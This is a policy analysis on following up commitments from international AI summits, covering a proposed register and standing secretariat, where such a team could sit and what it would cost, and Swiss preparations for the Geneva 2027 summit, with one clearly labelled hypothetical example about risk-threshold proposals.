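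*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a civil society article on the OECD's website from January 2025, proposed a central platform for discussions as well as decisions and action points. Publishing discussions is riskier, because officials speak less freely when they expect their words to be published. The team could keep notes of the discussions for future hosts and publish only the register.

If a text is ambiguous, the team could not rule on what it means. It could ask the signatories and print their different readings.

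### Agreeing what would count as done

According to Global Government Forum, one of the two pledges companies made in New Delhi was to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Either a blog post with a few usage figures or a five-year study would satisfy that wording. A reviewer who starts in 2028 and chooses one of these standards will seem unfair to somebody.

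The team would write to each company within weeks of the summit to ask what it plans to publish, where and by when. If a company answered that it would release data every March on how people in different occupations use its model, the team would put that in the register, so that anyone could check whether the company released the data on time.

Asking before the summit, when the company wants a place on the programme, would be easier still. The Asian group at the May workshop suggested that anyone proposing a session should have to name an owner and a review process for each commitment made there.

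The team would need at least one person who knows the subject well enough to recognise an empty answer, though it could not impose a better one. Signatories could also use these conversations to weaken their promises after the summit. The best protection is to keep the original wording at the top of the entry, with the signatory's definition beneath it, so that readers can see how they differ.

### Collecting reports on fixed dates

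Two reports a year would probably be enough, one about halfway between summits and one a month or two before the next. The form should be short and cover what the signatory has done, where the evidence is, what remains to be done and whether its plans have changed.

Many companies already fill in forms like this. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce describes the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire as a way to reduce fragmentation in AI governance. The OECD also has an index of countries' progress in carrying out its recommendation on AI. Where a signatory has answered a question for the OECD, the team should link to the answer and ask only about what is missing.

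The team's register should have one column for whether a signatory has reported and another for whether it has kept the commitment, since a government can do either without the other. On a test page for a pledge tracker, the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) has signatories submit an action plan, report their own progress and receive a label of active, at risk or inactive. Participants in the May workshop discussed a similar traffic-light system, borrowed from the UN process in which states review one another's human rights records. Such labels are easy to read, but they can confuse reporting with performance.

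The team could not compel anyone to report, and it could not judge confidential evidence. If a company says that unpublished tests show its model to be safely below a threshold, the team's few officials, without a laboratory or security clearance, could not check this. A national safety institute might have seen the results, and the team could ask whether it is willing to say so. If no institute says it has seen them, the register should make clear that the claim is the company's own.

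### Convening technical meetings

Technical disagreements are hard to settle by letter, so the team would also have to hold meetings, with a draft to discuss and someone taking notes. *The AI Action Summit and beyond* recommended working groups with well-defined mandates and clear membership rules, and listed risk thresholds and red lines among their possible subjects.

The expertise would have to come from the safety institutes, companies and universities, because a small team could not employ specialists in everything from toxicology to labour statistics. The team could chair meetings without having a draft of its own to defend. Invitations would be more awkward, and the team would need instructions from governments before sending any. For example, governments would have to decide whether a meeting on thresholds should include China, which did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement.

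### Briefing the next host

The team should start the handover before the old host's staff leave. For Geneva, the Swiss department responsible for the environment, transport, energy and communications is leading preparations with the foreign and economic ministries. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The Swiss government says it wants partnerships and initiatives that have an effect beyond the summit. The people who negotiate these will know which governments objected to which sentences, and whom to call in each capital.

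A good briefing would cover, in a few pages, what is unfinished, who is responsible for it, whom to call and what the new host might put on its agenda. However, the Swiss government would own its negotiating notes and could decline to share them.

Velasco and colleagues want hosts to keep final authority over what their summits produce, so a team under their scheme could ask early for a slot on the agenda but not demand one. They also suggest that three successive hosts agree a shared roadmap, modelled on an 18-month arrangement in the EU. A host would then have to decide deliberately to leave out an unfinished item that was already on the roadmap.

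### An illustration: the threshold proposals

The following example uses the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds to show how these tasks would fit together. The ministers' promise and its history are real, and so are the dates of the Geneva summit. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) gives them as 21 and 22 June 2027. The team, the replies and everything else after June 2027 are invented, except for a UN review in September 2027. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, and the example assumes a June summit.

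The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has 28 signatories, including the two hosts since Seoul, France and India, and the next two, Switzerland and the Emirates. All four therefore share responsibility for the missing proposals, and if the team pressed either new host to finish them, the work would be partly that host's own.

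This is how the entry might look on 1 July 2027. A real register would print the whole paragraph of the statement.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
| Source | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024, paragraph W3; paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 give the background |
| Wording | Ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds and defining dangerous capabilities, with the ambition of "developing proposals for consideration in advance of the AI Action Summit" |
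| Who owes it | 27 countries and the EU, jointly; no lead named |
| Due date | Before 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened |
| What counts as done | Not agreed |
| Evidence | No published proposals found; the Paris statement does not mention thresholds |
| Confidential evidence | None offered |
| Reports received | None requested before July 2027 |
| Status | Lapsed |
| Next step | Ask all 28 signatories by letter whether they will continue |

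The team cannot set a new deadline on its own, because the promise belongs to the ministers. It first has to find out whether they still want to keep it.

| Date | What the team does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Takes notes from the Swiss organisers before they disperse | Ministers in Geneva ask the team to keep a register and to publish signatories' answers |
| July | Publishes the entry and writes to all 28 signatories | A few reply at once |
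| September | Speaks to officials at the UN's review of its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation | 16 have answered by the deadline of 30 September |
| October | Sends reminders and gives the Emirati organisers their first briefing | 21 have now answered, one declines and six are silent |
| November | Publishes every answer | 12 wish to continue, six consider the matter closed and three say they are handling it elsewhere |
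| December | Arranges a call among the 12 | They choose a lead country and agree what would count as done |
| February 2028 | Convenes a two-day technical meeting | Officials and scientists work on a draft |
| March | Asks the host for an hour on the agenda | The host promises to consider it |
| April | Collects a progress report from each of the 12 | The lead country circulates a final draft |
| May | Updates the entry | The lead country publishes the paper |
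| June | Records what ministers do with it | The summit opens |

Ministers alone could give the mandate in the first row. Heads of state and government will not meet at the Geneva summit, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*, but ministers made this promise at Seoul.

The July letter has three questions. Did your government write or contribute to any proposals before the Paris summit? Does it intend to continue? If so, what would it regard as a finished proposal? A ministry can answer them in half a page, so it has less excuse to delay.

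On 12 October one ministry, in Country A, writes back that it does not comment on statements by a previous government. The team has no power to insist. It sends the ministry the lines it means to publish, allows ten working days for factual corrections and offers space for a short statement. Then it publishes this:

> Country A signed the statement on 22 May 2024. The team asked Country A on 5 July 2027 whether it would continue this work and sent a reminder on 1 October. The ministry declined to answer on 12 October. The team has found no published proposals from Country A.

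The team does not write that Country A broke its promise or opposes thresholds. The refusal proves neither, and Country A may have worked on a draft it never released. For the six governments that did not answer, the team writes "no reply", because its letter may have reached the wrong office.

A few lines like these are a mild sanction, and some governments would ignore them. But a member of Country A's parliament could now ask the minister why the ministry had refused to answer. The other signatories would also know not to wait for Country A.

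In December the 12 willing governments agree that publishing a discussion paper would fulfil the commitment, provided the paper names at least one dangerous capability and suggests where the risk becomes severe. They do not have to agree on a limit, so the paper can set out two rival options.

The February meeting covers the capability that ministers described most plainly at Seoul, the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. The scientists have to decide how much assistance is meaningful. One group wants to compare what untrained people can do using a model with what they can do using an ordinary internet search, and to call the risk severe when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Another group thinks such trials take too long and prefers expert judgement based on faster tests. The paper includes both options and the objections to each.

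During the meeting, an official from one safety institute says her institute has tested an unreleased model that would already cross the line under either option. She cannot show anyone the results, so the team cannot evaluate the claim and should not try. With her institute's permission, the team records that the institute says it has relevant results the other governments have not seen. A second institute with access to the model could confirm the finding, but only if both governments and the company agreed.

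When the paper appears in May, more than three years overdue, the team changes the status from "Lapsed" to "Delivered late by 12 of 28 signatories". If the host still leaves the paper off the agenda, the team notes that it asked for a slot and did not get one, and adds the item to the briefing for the next host.

The outcome could easily be worse. If only two governments had wanted to continue, they might have decided a paper was not worth writing, and the team would have marked the item "Closed". That would still be an improvement on 2025, when the public got no answer.

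### What Partnership on AI tracks

Partnership on AI has come closest to offering such a register. After New Delhi it promised to track progress on "past and future commitments" from the summits and to state clearly what governments had agreed at each one. On 6 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, it announced the Global AI Progress Hub, which its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes as a public tracker.

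The Hub differs from what was promised in February. It invites organisations to document their work on responsible AI, their progress and its effects, so its entries are self-reported. According to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, the Hub follows the organisation's own strategic plan. It will start with Partnership on AI's partners and eventually expand to include summit outcomes and international commitments. The early contributors named in the announcement (Partnership on AI, 2026) were BBC StoryWorks and a New America series on AI for middle powers. Neither organisation signed the Seoul commitments.

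According to the announcement, the Hub "will begin to track actions emerging from international summits", and the public will be able to use it from spring 2027. As announced, it does not yet track the summit texts and has no date for starting, and outsiders will first see it only weeks or months before Geneva. It is not clear whether it will list each promise word for word or only activities that somebody connects with a summit.

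In the programme for the launch event (Partnership on AI, 2026), what appears to be the same project has a more exact name, the Responsible AI Action Registry. Organisations enter what they have done in a registry of actions, so it misses the promises they have not kept. Nobody would submit an entry for the threshold proposals, for example, since nobody has published any. To catch a lapse, a tracker has to list the promises first and leave the space beside each unmet one visibly empty.

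An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will accompany the Hub and assess whether the recorded actions are producing results. A working group with members from inside and outside the partnership will guide its method. The report could correct some of the optimism in self-reported entries, but Partnership on AI says it will evaluate what is in the Hub, so it may have the same gaps.

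Independence is also a question. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI in 2016, and some of its partners are helping to pay for the new work. All five founders signed the Seoul commitments, Facebook as Meta. If the Hub does come to cover Seoul, its treatment of IBM will be a fair test of its candor, because IBM had still not published a framework for severe risks as of December 2025.

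The Global Network Initiative has called for a review of past commitments but has not offered to keep a register itself. In its brief after New Delhi, it also asked for clarity about how governments will choose future hosts and coordinate agendas. At the May workshop, the North American group imagined a scheme like the Initiative's own, with named members and annual reviews, but conceded that a lighter tracker might be a more realistic start.

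### Official and outside trackers

Outside groups can criticize more bluntly than a standing team can. The Midas Project gave six Seoul signatories an F, and the ITU still used its tracker in an official report. A standing team that gave a government an F would probably get fewer answers the following year, and perhaps less money.

Outsiders can also cover companies that promised nothing. In May 2026 Partnership on AI published a study of 13 developers, which AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarises. Nine had signed commitments at Seoul. The other four, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI, DeepSeek and Stability AI, had not, and an official register of summit commitments would leave them out however powerful their models became. Journalists can also publish leaked drafts, as Transformer did before the Paris summit, but a standing team that did this would lose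 the trust of every host.

But outsiders depend heavily on what others choose to publish. The same study found that several leading developers were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to share anything. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still has little idea how common harms and serious incidents are. An official team would not automatically get that information either, but it could write to a ministry or company on behalf of governments that had asked for an answer. A ministry or company that refused would then be refusing those governments.

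An outside group also has no right to brief a host or ask for an item on the agenda. It needs signatories' cooperation to agree with them in advance on what would count as meeting a commitment. Its priorities may also change. Partnership on AI's plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity, which may leave little room for limits on the most dangerous models.

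The two kinds of tracker would work best side by side. The team could publish the wording, the dates and the signatories' replies for anyone to download, and leave the grading to outside groups, which would have more time for it if they didn't have to search for documents. Those groups could also check the team's register against the summit texts and ask why any promise was missing, such as one that embarrassed the current host.

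## What form could a secretariat take, and who would host and pay for it?

A secretariat's staff would need an employer, a budget and somebody to report to. These arrangements affect whether governments answer their questions about past commitments. A ministry could reply quite differently to the same questions depending on whether they came from a British civil servant, an OECD analyst or a Geneva charity.

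The memo by Velasco and colleagues is still the fullest treatment of the subject. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, put it online on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened. The memo's thirty authors included Henry de Zoete, who had helped Britain prepare the Seoul summit; two employees of Google DeepMind; and several researchers at Chinese institutions. Not all thirty necessarily agreed with every recommendation.

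### Three ways to staff the series

Under light coordination, the host does nearly everything, perhaps with a small working group, and a troika helps with the handover. This is cheap and lets the host respond quickly to political changes. But a troika risks patchy records and lost knowledge, and Velasco and colleagues also expect support to vary from one host to the next. They think it plausible that informal support works less well as membership grows. That would be a serious problem for this series, since Bletchley had 28 countries and India's Ministry of External Affairs now lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration.

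The summit series has already used parts of the troika model, mostly by accident. Britain helped run the Seoul summit, and India co-chaired Paris before hosting its own. But a Swiss official called the Paris arrangement "a last-minute decision" in Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday*, and India did not invite the Swiss to co-host in New Delhi. The practice may return in Geneva, where the United Arab Emirates will co-host before holding its own summit in 2028, according to Aljundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. Emirati officials could then learn from the Swiss during the work, but they would have no duty to give the next host the same opportunity.

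A formal secretariat, at the other extreme, has its own funding, staff and decision-making process, so no single government or company controls it. An international organisation might house it, or governments might create it by treaty. Velasco and colleagues say this form offers the most continuity and expertise, and the authority to track commitments on everyone's behalf. It can also help keep powerful participants from getting their way. But it costs the most, requires long negotiations to set up and makes the summit series less flexible. The host organisation or country may also gain influence over it.

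The standing team, which the memo calls the "hybrid/incremental" model, falls between these two. A small core team works beside a larger one that each host appoints, and the host still shapes the agenda and decides whom to invite. The claimed benefits are fairly modest: some institutional memory, steadier operations, and the option of adding staff later. The standing team needs continuing money and coordination, and it may react more slowly than a team that answers only to the host.

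### Why the memo favours a small team

Velasco and colleagues chose the core team because they wanted continuity without a new bureaucracy. They argue that moving to a formal secretariat too early would use up resources and could make the series less adaptable. If governments start small, they can build trust and find out whether the summits are worth keeping and what support they need.

The summits' history strengthens this argument. They began without a founding agreement, and the memo warns that this "reverse" path may make later negotiations more complex. Governments would be arguing about membership, money and control when four hosts are already used to deciding these things themselves and dozens of countries expect an invitation. A formal secretariat would need most of those arguments settled before it opened, while a team of five could start with a short mandate and a few willing governments.

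According to the memo, the main risk of any permanent structure is that hosts would lose the freedom that has helped draw senior politicians to the summits. A leader's personal effort also gives her sherpa leverage in negotiations.

How much a team would limit this freedom depends on what it controls. A team that only kept records of past promises would leave the guest list, speakers and theme to the host. With such a team in place, France could still have held the summit it wanted in 2025, though the team might have publicly noted that the threshold proposals were missing. Giving the team or a committee power over the agenda would be a much bigger change, and the memo also proposes something close to that.

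### Two tracks, a committee and a meeting in between

Velasco and colleagues would split each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with advanced AI, including cross-border risks, and would produce any political declarations. Track 2 would cover the use of AI in the public interest and would be open to many more countries. The split is meant to let a small group reach firm agreements while the wider summit continues.

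The suggested members of Track 1 are Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the UK, the US and the EU. Governments would choose members by criteria such as AI capabilities, regulations and whether leading developers fall under their laws. The leading companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

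Switzerland is not on this list. Under the memo's rules, only Track 1 members could bid to host, so Switzerland, which is now preparing the Geneva summit, would not have qualified unless the group had admitted it first. No African or Latin American country is on the list either. The memo calls for hosting to rotate among regions, including Africa, but an African country could bid only after joining the core group. The memo anticipates complaints about "a small club of rich countries" and proposes reviewing the criteria from time to time.

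A steering committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year roadmap and set the agenda for their track. The host would set the agenda for Track 2 and have the final say on what its summit produced. The committee could therefore have put risk thresholds on the programme in Paris, and France could still have left them out of the statement. This protects the host's freedom but sacrifices some continuity. The memo does not specify how the committee would decide when China and the US disagreed, which could well happen often.

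Under the memo's proposal, this core group would meet once a year between summits, in the host's country, online or elsewhere. The participants would check on earlier promises, discuss the latest scientific findings and prepare for the next summit. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that this could create two classes of participant and would complicate planning.

The case for a meeting between summits has grown stronger since they wrote. Seoul came about six months after Bletchley, but Geneva will come about sixteen months after New Delhi. With longer gaps, more of the officials who made a promise will have left their posts by the next summit.

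A small team would have to decide how to serve two tracks. If it worked only for Track 1, it would follow up on thresholds and testing for sixteen members, but nobody would follow up on the New Delhi initiatives on access to AI, which matter more to many of the other endorsers. Those endorsers would have good reason to call it the rich countries' secretariat. Including promises from both tracks in the register would avoid this, and would add little work as long as the number of promises stayed as low as it has been.

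### What had changed by July 2026

Under the memo's timetable, governments were to name the hosts of the next three summits and begin setting up the secretariat within six months. Within a year they were to settle who could take part, share an agenda among successive hosts and agree standard procedures for the handover. Then they would review how it was working and whether the series needed more support.

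Eighteen months later, in their update *One Year Later*, Velasco and colleagues welcomed the wider participation in Paris and New Delhi and the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they thought the series' informal structures still limited its long-term effect on policy.

| Recommended in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead, by bids within each region | Hosts announced through 2028, but chosen informally |
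| Keep a core team from one summit to the next | Secretariat still ad hoc |
| Divide participation into two tracks | Not in place; proposed again |
| Share the agenda among three successive hosts | Agendas still driven by the host; proposed again |
| Hold technical meetings between summits | Proposed again |
| Work regularly with the UN | The UN has started its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

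The clearest progress is that hosts have been named through 2028, though the memo's method contributed little to this. Switzerland and the Emirates competed to host the 2027 summit. An Indian official told Hindustan Times that the process favours whoever moves first, "like putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it". The interested country then negotiates with others, and the current host is not much involved.

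In 2026 Velasco and colleagues asked for "a more durable secretariat" and gave a more pointed reason than before. They don't want the summits' growth and wider public engagement to come "at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI governance".

### Where the team could sit

The choice of host matters because the secretariat would have to ask awkward questions of countries that distrust one another. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs includes China and the US, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments have said little in public about which host they would accept, so any judgement about which one they would trust has to rest on each body's membership and how governments have treated it before.

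**The OECD** could probably set up a secretariat soonest. It already collects the Hiroshima reports from AI developers and serves the Global Partnership on AI, so it has the staff, the contacts and a working questionnaire. The G7 governments and the companies that filed reports have shown that they trust it with this kind of task.

China is not a member of the OECD, and Velasco and colleagues give this as an example of how the choice of organisation can damage trust. India and the Emirates, the hosts in 2026 and 2028, are not members either. The memo cites the OECD's support for the G20 as a possible model for a core team, but notes that this support has been controversial. China belongs to the G20, so it has at least worked with OECD staff in a forum the OECD did not control. It might accept their help with paperwork there and still object to OECD officials describing its record on AI.

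An OECD team might also favour the OECD's own tools. If a signatory asked what would count as keeping a vague promise, the easy answer would be adopting an OECD principle or filling in an OECD questionnaire.

**A UN body** would have the widest membership. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, brought delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, whose co-chairs are to update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to a speaker at a UN briefing. Many countries outside the group of leading AI developers would consider the UN the fairest choice because they already have a seat there.

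The US is the most likely to object, since it reportedly wanted the Paris statement to leave out the UN altogether. Some companies might also be wary of a body in which only governments have votes. A team that had to satisfy every UN member before publishing a register could take a long time to publish anything blunt.

The Internet Governance Forum is a closer fit than most UN bodies. It is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups with its own secretariat, and at the May 2026 workshop several participants told the Global Network Initiative that the forum's work between meetings was worth copying. The General Assembly has granted the forum permanent status, but having a permanent staff has evidently not settled what the forum is for. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* describes an expert report, published by the forum's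 secretariat that May, with 68 recommendations, many of them on making the forum more relevant to policy.

The ITU is another possible host within the UN system. The Geneva summit will run back-to-back with the ITU's AI for Good summit, so the two events will already share visitors and some planning. But as host, the ITU would be serving a rival to its own yearly AI summit, and it could be tempted to merge the two.

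**A national AI safety institute** has technical knowledge that the other possible hosts lack. Britain's AISI is the obvious candidate, because it already houses staff for the *International AI Safety Report* and coordinates the network of institutes. The report's 2026 edition shows that governments, including China's, will work with a team inside one country's civil service when the team's task is narrow.

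Following up on promises would require more trust than summarising science. Britain signed most of the texts, so its officials would be recording their own government's lapses along with everyone else's. China is outside the network of institutes, and Velasco and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could make China feel excluded. AISI also depends on companies to let it test their models voluntarily, so it might hesitate to publish an unflattering entry about a company whose next model it wants to test.

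**A small office in Geneva** has the most enthusiastic support, much of it from Switzerland. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July 2026 that "Geneva is the natural home for this work," according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. He said Switzerland wanted stable and effective processes for international dialogue on AI, and pointed to the international organisations and diplomatic missions already in the city. Many governments would therefore already have diplomats near the office.

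The best account of the Swiss case is GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which draws on a round table in April 2026 and 55 written submissions. Contributors praised the country's neutrality and ability to bring different groups together. Some thought neutrality was a weaker argument than the credibility Switzerland had earned through durable institutions such as its financial regulator. Many were frustrated with summits that end in principles, and the organisers concluded that the Geneva summit's results should have "a credible follow-up mechanism".

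This is weak evidence about what other countries think. Two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate the round table, the first question asked about Switzerland's particular strengths, and GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation say the findings do not come from a representative survey. But there are other reasons to take Geneva seriously. Switzerland is outside both the G7 and the EU, and the 2025 memo recommended neutral venues for the summits because they make it easier for all the major AI powers to attend.

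China might nevertheless prefer a structure it had helped to design. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes Chinese ambitions to build alternative institutions for AI governance. Washington could also regard an office in Geneva as a UN body in all but name. Civil society groups from poorer countries said at the Global Network Initiative workshop that their visas are sometimes denied and that they rarely have the money to travel to cities like Geneva. Online meetings would help, but they would not give these groups access to the informal conversations that diplomats in Geneva have all year.

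**A non-governmental body** could start before governments agree. Partnership on AI has promised to track summit commitments, and Diplo, which trains diplomats, has offered something more like an archive. Its AI-supported systems for reporting on meetings and preserving knowledge are meant to strengthen institutional memory, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI*. Researchers and campaigners would probably trust such a body more than a ministry, provided they knew who paid for it. Governments would have less reason to answer its letters or share their notes, and some would object to any group that took money from the companies in the register.

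None of these options would suit everyone, but the organisation that employs the team need not direct its work. An existing organisation in Geneva could pay the salaries and provide office space, while the past, present and next summit hosts approved the work plan and appointed the head. The OECD or AISI could answer technical questions without deciding what went into the register. This arrangement would limit the Geneva organisation's influence and seems the least likely to give either China or the US a good reason to refuse. But it would be prone to delay, because three governments would have to agree on the work plan and one of them would leave the group after every summit.

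### What it might cost

Velasco and colleagues give no figures for staffing or cost. The estimates below assume that each member of staff costs $200,000 a year, including pension and office space in an expensive city. They also assume that meetings, travel, translation and a website cost $500,000 a year for a small team and $1 million for a formal secretariat. The totals are therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude.

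| Form | Permanent staff | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light coordination with a troika | None | Little beyond the host's own budget |
| Small core team | 3 to 8 | $1.1 million to $2.1 million |
| Formal secretariat | 20 to 40 | $5 million to $9 million |

The Open Government Partnership's 2014 budget of $3.4 million gives a rough check on the cost. Even allowing for higher prices since then, a summit team should cost less because, unlike the partnership, it would not have to assess anyone. The Safety Report's secretariat has fourteen people, who at $200,000 each would cost $2.8 million a year, but only if they all worked on the report full-time.

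In a team of five, one person could run the secretariat and deal with hosts, another could keep the register, two could handle governments and companies, and a technical adviser could prepare the meetings. On the same assumptions, this team would cost $1.5 million a year. If the memo's sixteen proposed Track 1 members split the cost equally, each would pay about $94,000 a year, less than half the assumed cost of one staff member.

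### Who should pay

The sums are small enough for one rich government to pay for everything. Each host could pay for its own year, as it does for the summit, but the team would then have to ask every new host for its wages while reminding that host of unmet commitments. A single permanent donor would be more reliable, but it could easily put pressure on the team when the register recorded one of the donor's own lapses.

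Contributions from several governments would be safer, preferably paid in advance for two summits so that no government could cut its funding in response to an entry in the register. Limiting each government's share, to a quarter of the budget for example, would let the team survive the loss of any one contributor. The smallest contributors might pay a token amount. If only contributors could choose the head or see drafts, the register would come to look as if rich countries had bought it.

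Governments could also lend staff, as APEC's members do. This would cut the cash needed for a team of five to perhaps $500,000 a year and bring in people who know how their own ministries work. But officials on loan usually return to their ministries and may want promotion there, so the team would need a rule that nobody handles entries about the government that lent them. At least the head and the keeper of the register should be hired on their own contracts rather than lent.

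Companies should not pay for the register, because it would record whether they had kept their own promises. They have plenty of money and a legitimate interest in a well-run summit, but even a scrupulous team would struggle to convince readers that a donor had earned a favourable entry. Foundations are a better source, although some have strong views on AI risk and fund groups that campaign on it, and governments less worried about severe risks would soon point this out.

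The remaining objection is that a small team would grow. Velasco and colleagues see the ability to add staff gradually as an advantage, and plan a review after the first year. But the team could also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Each summit launches new initiatives that need support, and an existing team is a convenient place to put them. After several summits, the five-person team that wrote letters could have thirty staff and be organising workshops.

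Governments could guard against this by giving the team a short list of tasks, a fixed number of posts and an end date. Its mandate could expire after the second summit unless ministers renewed it. They would then have to review how many signatories had answered, how many vague promises had been given a date, and whether the new host had used the briefing. The end date would make it harder to recruit good people, since the job might last only two or three years.

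## Could governments agree on a standing team by the Geneva summit?

The Geneva summit will open at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 June 2027 and last two days. By December 2026 the Swiss government had settled the summit's theme and budget and chosen the person in charge. It does not appear to have publicly proposed a secretariat, a commitment register or a review of commitments made at earlier summits.

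### What Switzerland has planned

The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One priority is AI as a source of prosperity, and another is its safe and responsible use. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), issued by the Swiss cabinet on 12 August, made Fabiola Gianotti responsible for overall coordination. As delegate, she will help set the summit's direction, bring in senior people from Switzerland and abroad, and promote possible initiatives. She is probably the member of the Swiss team most likely to champion a standing team. But her published tasks all concern the summit itself, and the government has not said who will look after its results once her work ends.

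*Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official page of the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), describes a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", which are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Participants could use these events to propose ways of following up on commitments.

According to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026), Swiss officials called "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance a key priority and said they wanted to build on all four earlier summits. Of the stated aims, this one comes closest to a secretariat. A permanent staff would fit it, but so would a fixed calendar, a rule for choosing hosts or a yearly meeting of officials.

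Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has been more specific about other goals. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that he told a business audience in Bern in September that the summit should show investors that Switzerland is the best place for AI projects. In July he said he would regret it if the risks of AI were the centre of attention by the end of the summit, according to cash's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*. Switzerland wants to use the summit to promote itself, as France and India did with theirs.

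Rösti has one plan that would carry work forward. He wants governments to agree on a joint declaration in Geneva and develop it further a year later, when the United Arab Emirates hosts, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). No earlier host had said in advance that the next summit should continue its text. Somebody would have to track what the Geneva declaration left open and prepare the second version, but Rösti has not said who.

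### A small budget

The Swiss government puts the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million, and its planning papers show that even this was hard to find. *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) is a set of documents that officials released under Switzerland's freedom of information law. They come from the two departments preparing the summit, UVEK (communications) and EDA (foreign affairs). In June 2025 the departments expected to spend about CHF 5 million, compared with roughly CHF 43 million for Bletchley and €13 million for Paris before security costs. They had CHF 2 million in cash from one department and CHF 1.4 million in staff and services from the other.

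The Federal Council supported the summit on condition that it needed no extra federal money, so the departments had to find about CHF 2 million elsewhere. They approached cantons, companies, foundations and universities. By their next report they had pledges worth CHF 2.5 million, of which CHF 750,000 was still only verbal. The Federal Council has since said that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

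A team of five would cost an estimated $1.5 million a year, as discussed earlier, or perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the cost of the whole summit. Switzerland can afford that, but its government looked for sponsors to cover a two-day event, so it seems unlikely to volunteer to pay for a permanent office alone.

Cost also affects who will attend. UVEK and EDA recommended a meeting of ministers because protecting presidents and prime ministers would have added several million francs. Rösti has since presented the choice as a way to get concrete results. In July he planned to also invite the leaders of earlier host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours, cash reported. In September, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*, he again said representatives of the earlier hosts would be invited. That would bring together every government that has hosted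 one of these summits, a good opportunity to review the unfinished commitments.

### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

Members of parliament have asked for more than Rösti has. In early October 2026, members of every group in the National Council, the larger chamber, called on the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They said that being a good host was not enough and asked for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, described this as growing political pressure on a minister who favours weak regulation.

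Their motions would instruct the government to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They would also require it to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. According to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, the Federal Council said it was ready to accept the motions but gave no reasons. The National Council had yet to vote. A Swiss motion binds the government only when both chambers have passed it, so a formal instruction might not arrive until a few months before the summit.

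The motions do not ask for a secretariat, but verifying results requires people who stay on the job after the summit ends, and a verification network needs coordinators. If the motions pass, a Swiss official who wanted a standing team could cite them.

Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues made a more ambitious proposal. They wanted the government to use the summit to begin work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from very powerful models. The Federal Council shared some of their concern but recommended rejecting the proposal, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November. Most permanent secretariats began with a treaty, so this decision makes a formal secretariat less likely to come out of Geneva, but a small team would not need a treaty.

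Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament behind the motions on extreme risks, wants the world to negotiate rules for the biggest risks from critical AI systems in Geneva, as it has done for large banks in Basel. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, also wrote that the Federal Council had "got an appetite" after some initial hesitation, though he is not a neutral judge of his own campaign's progress.

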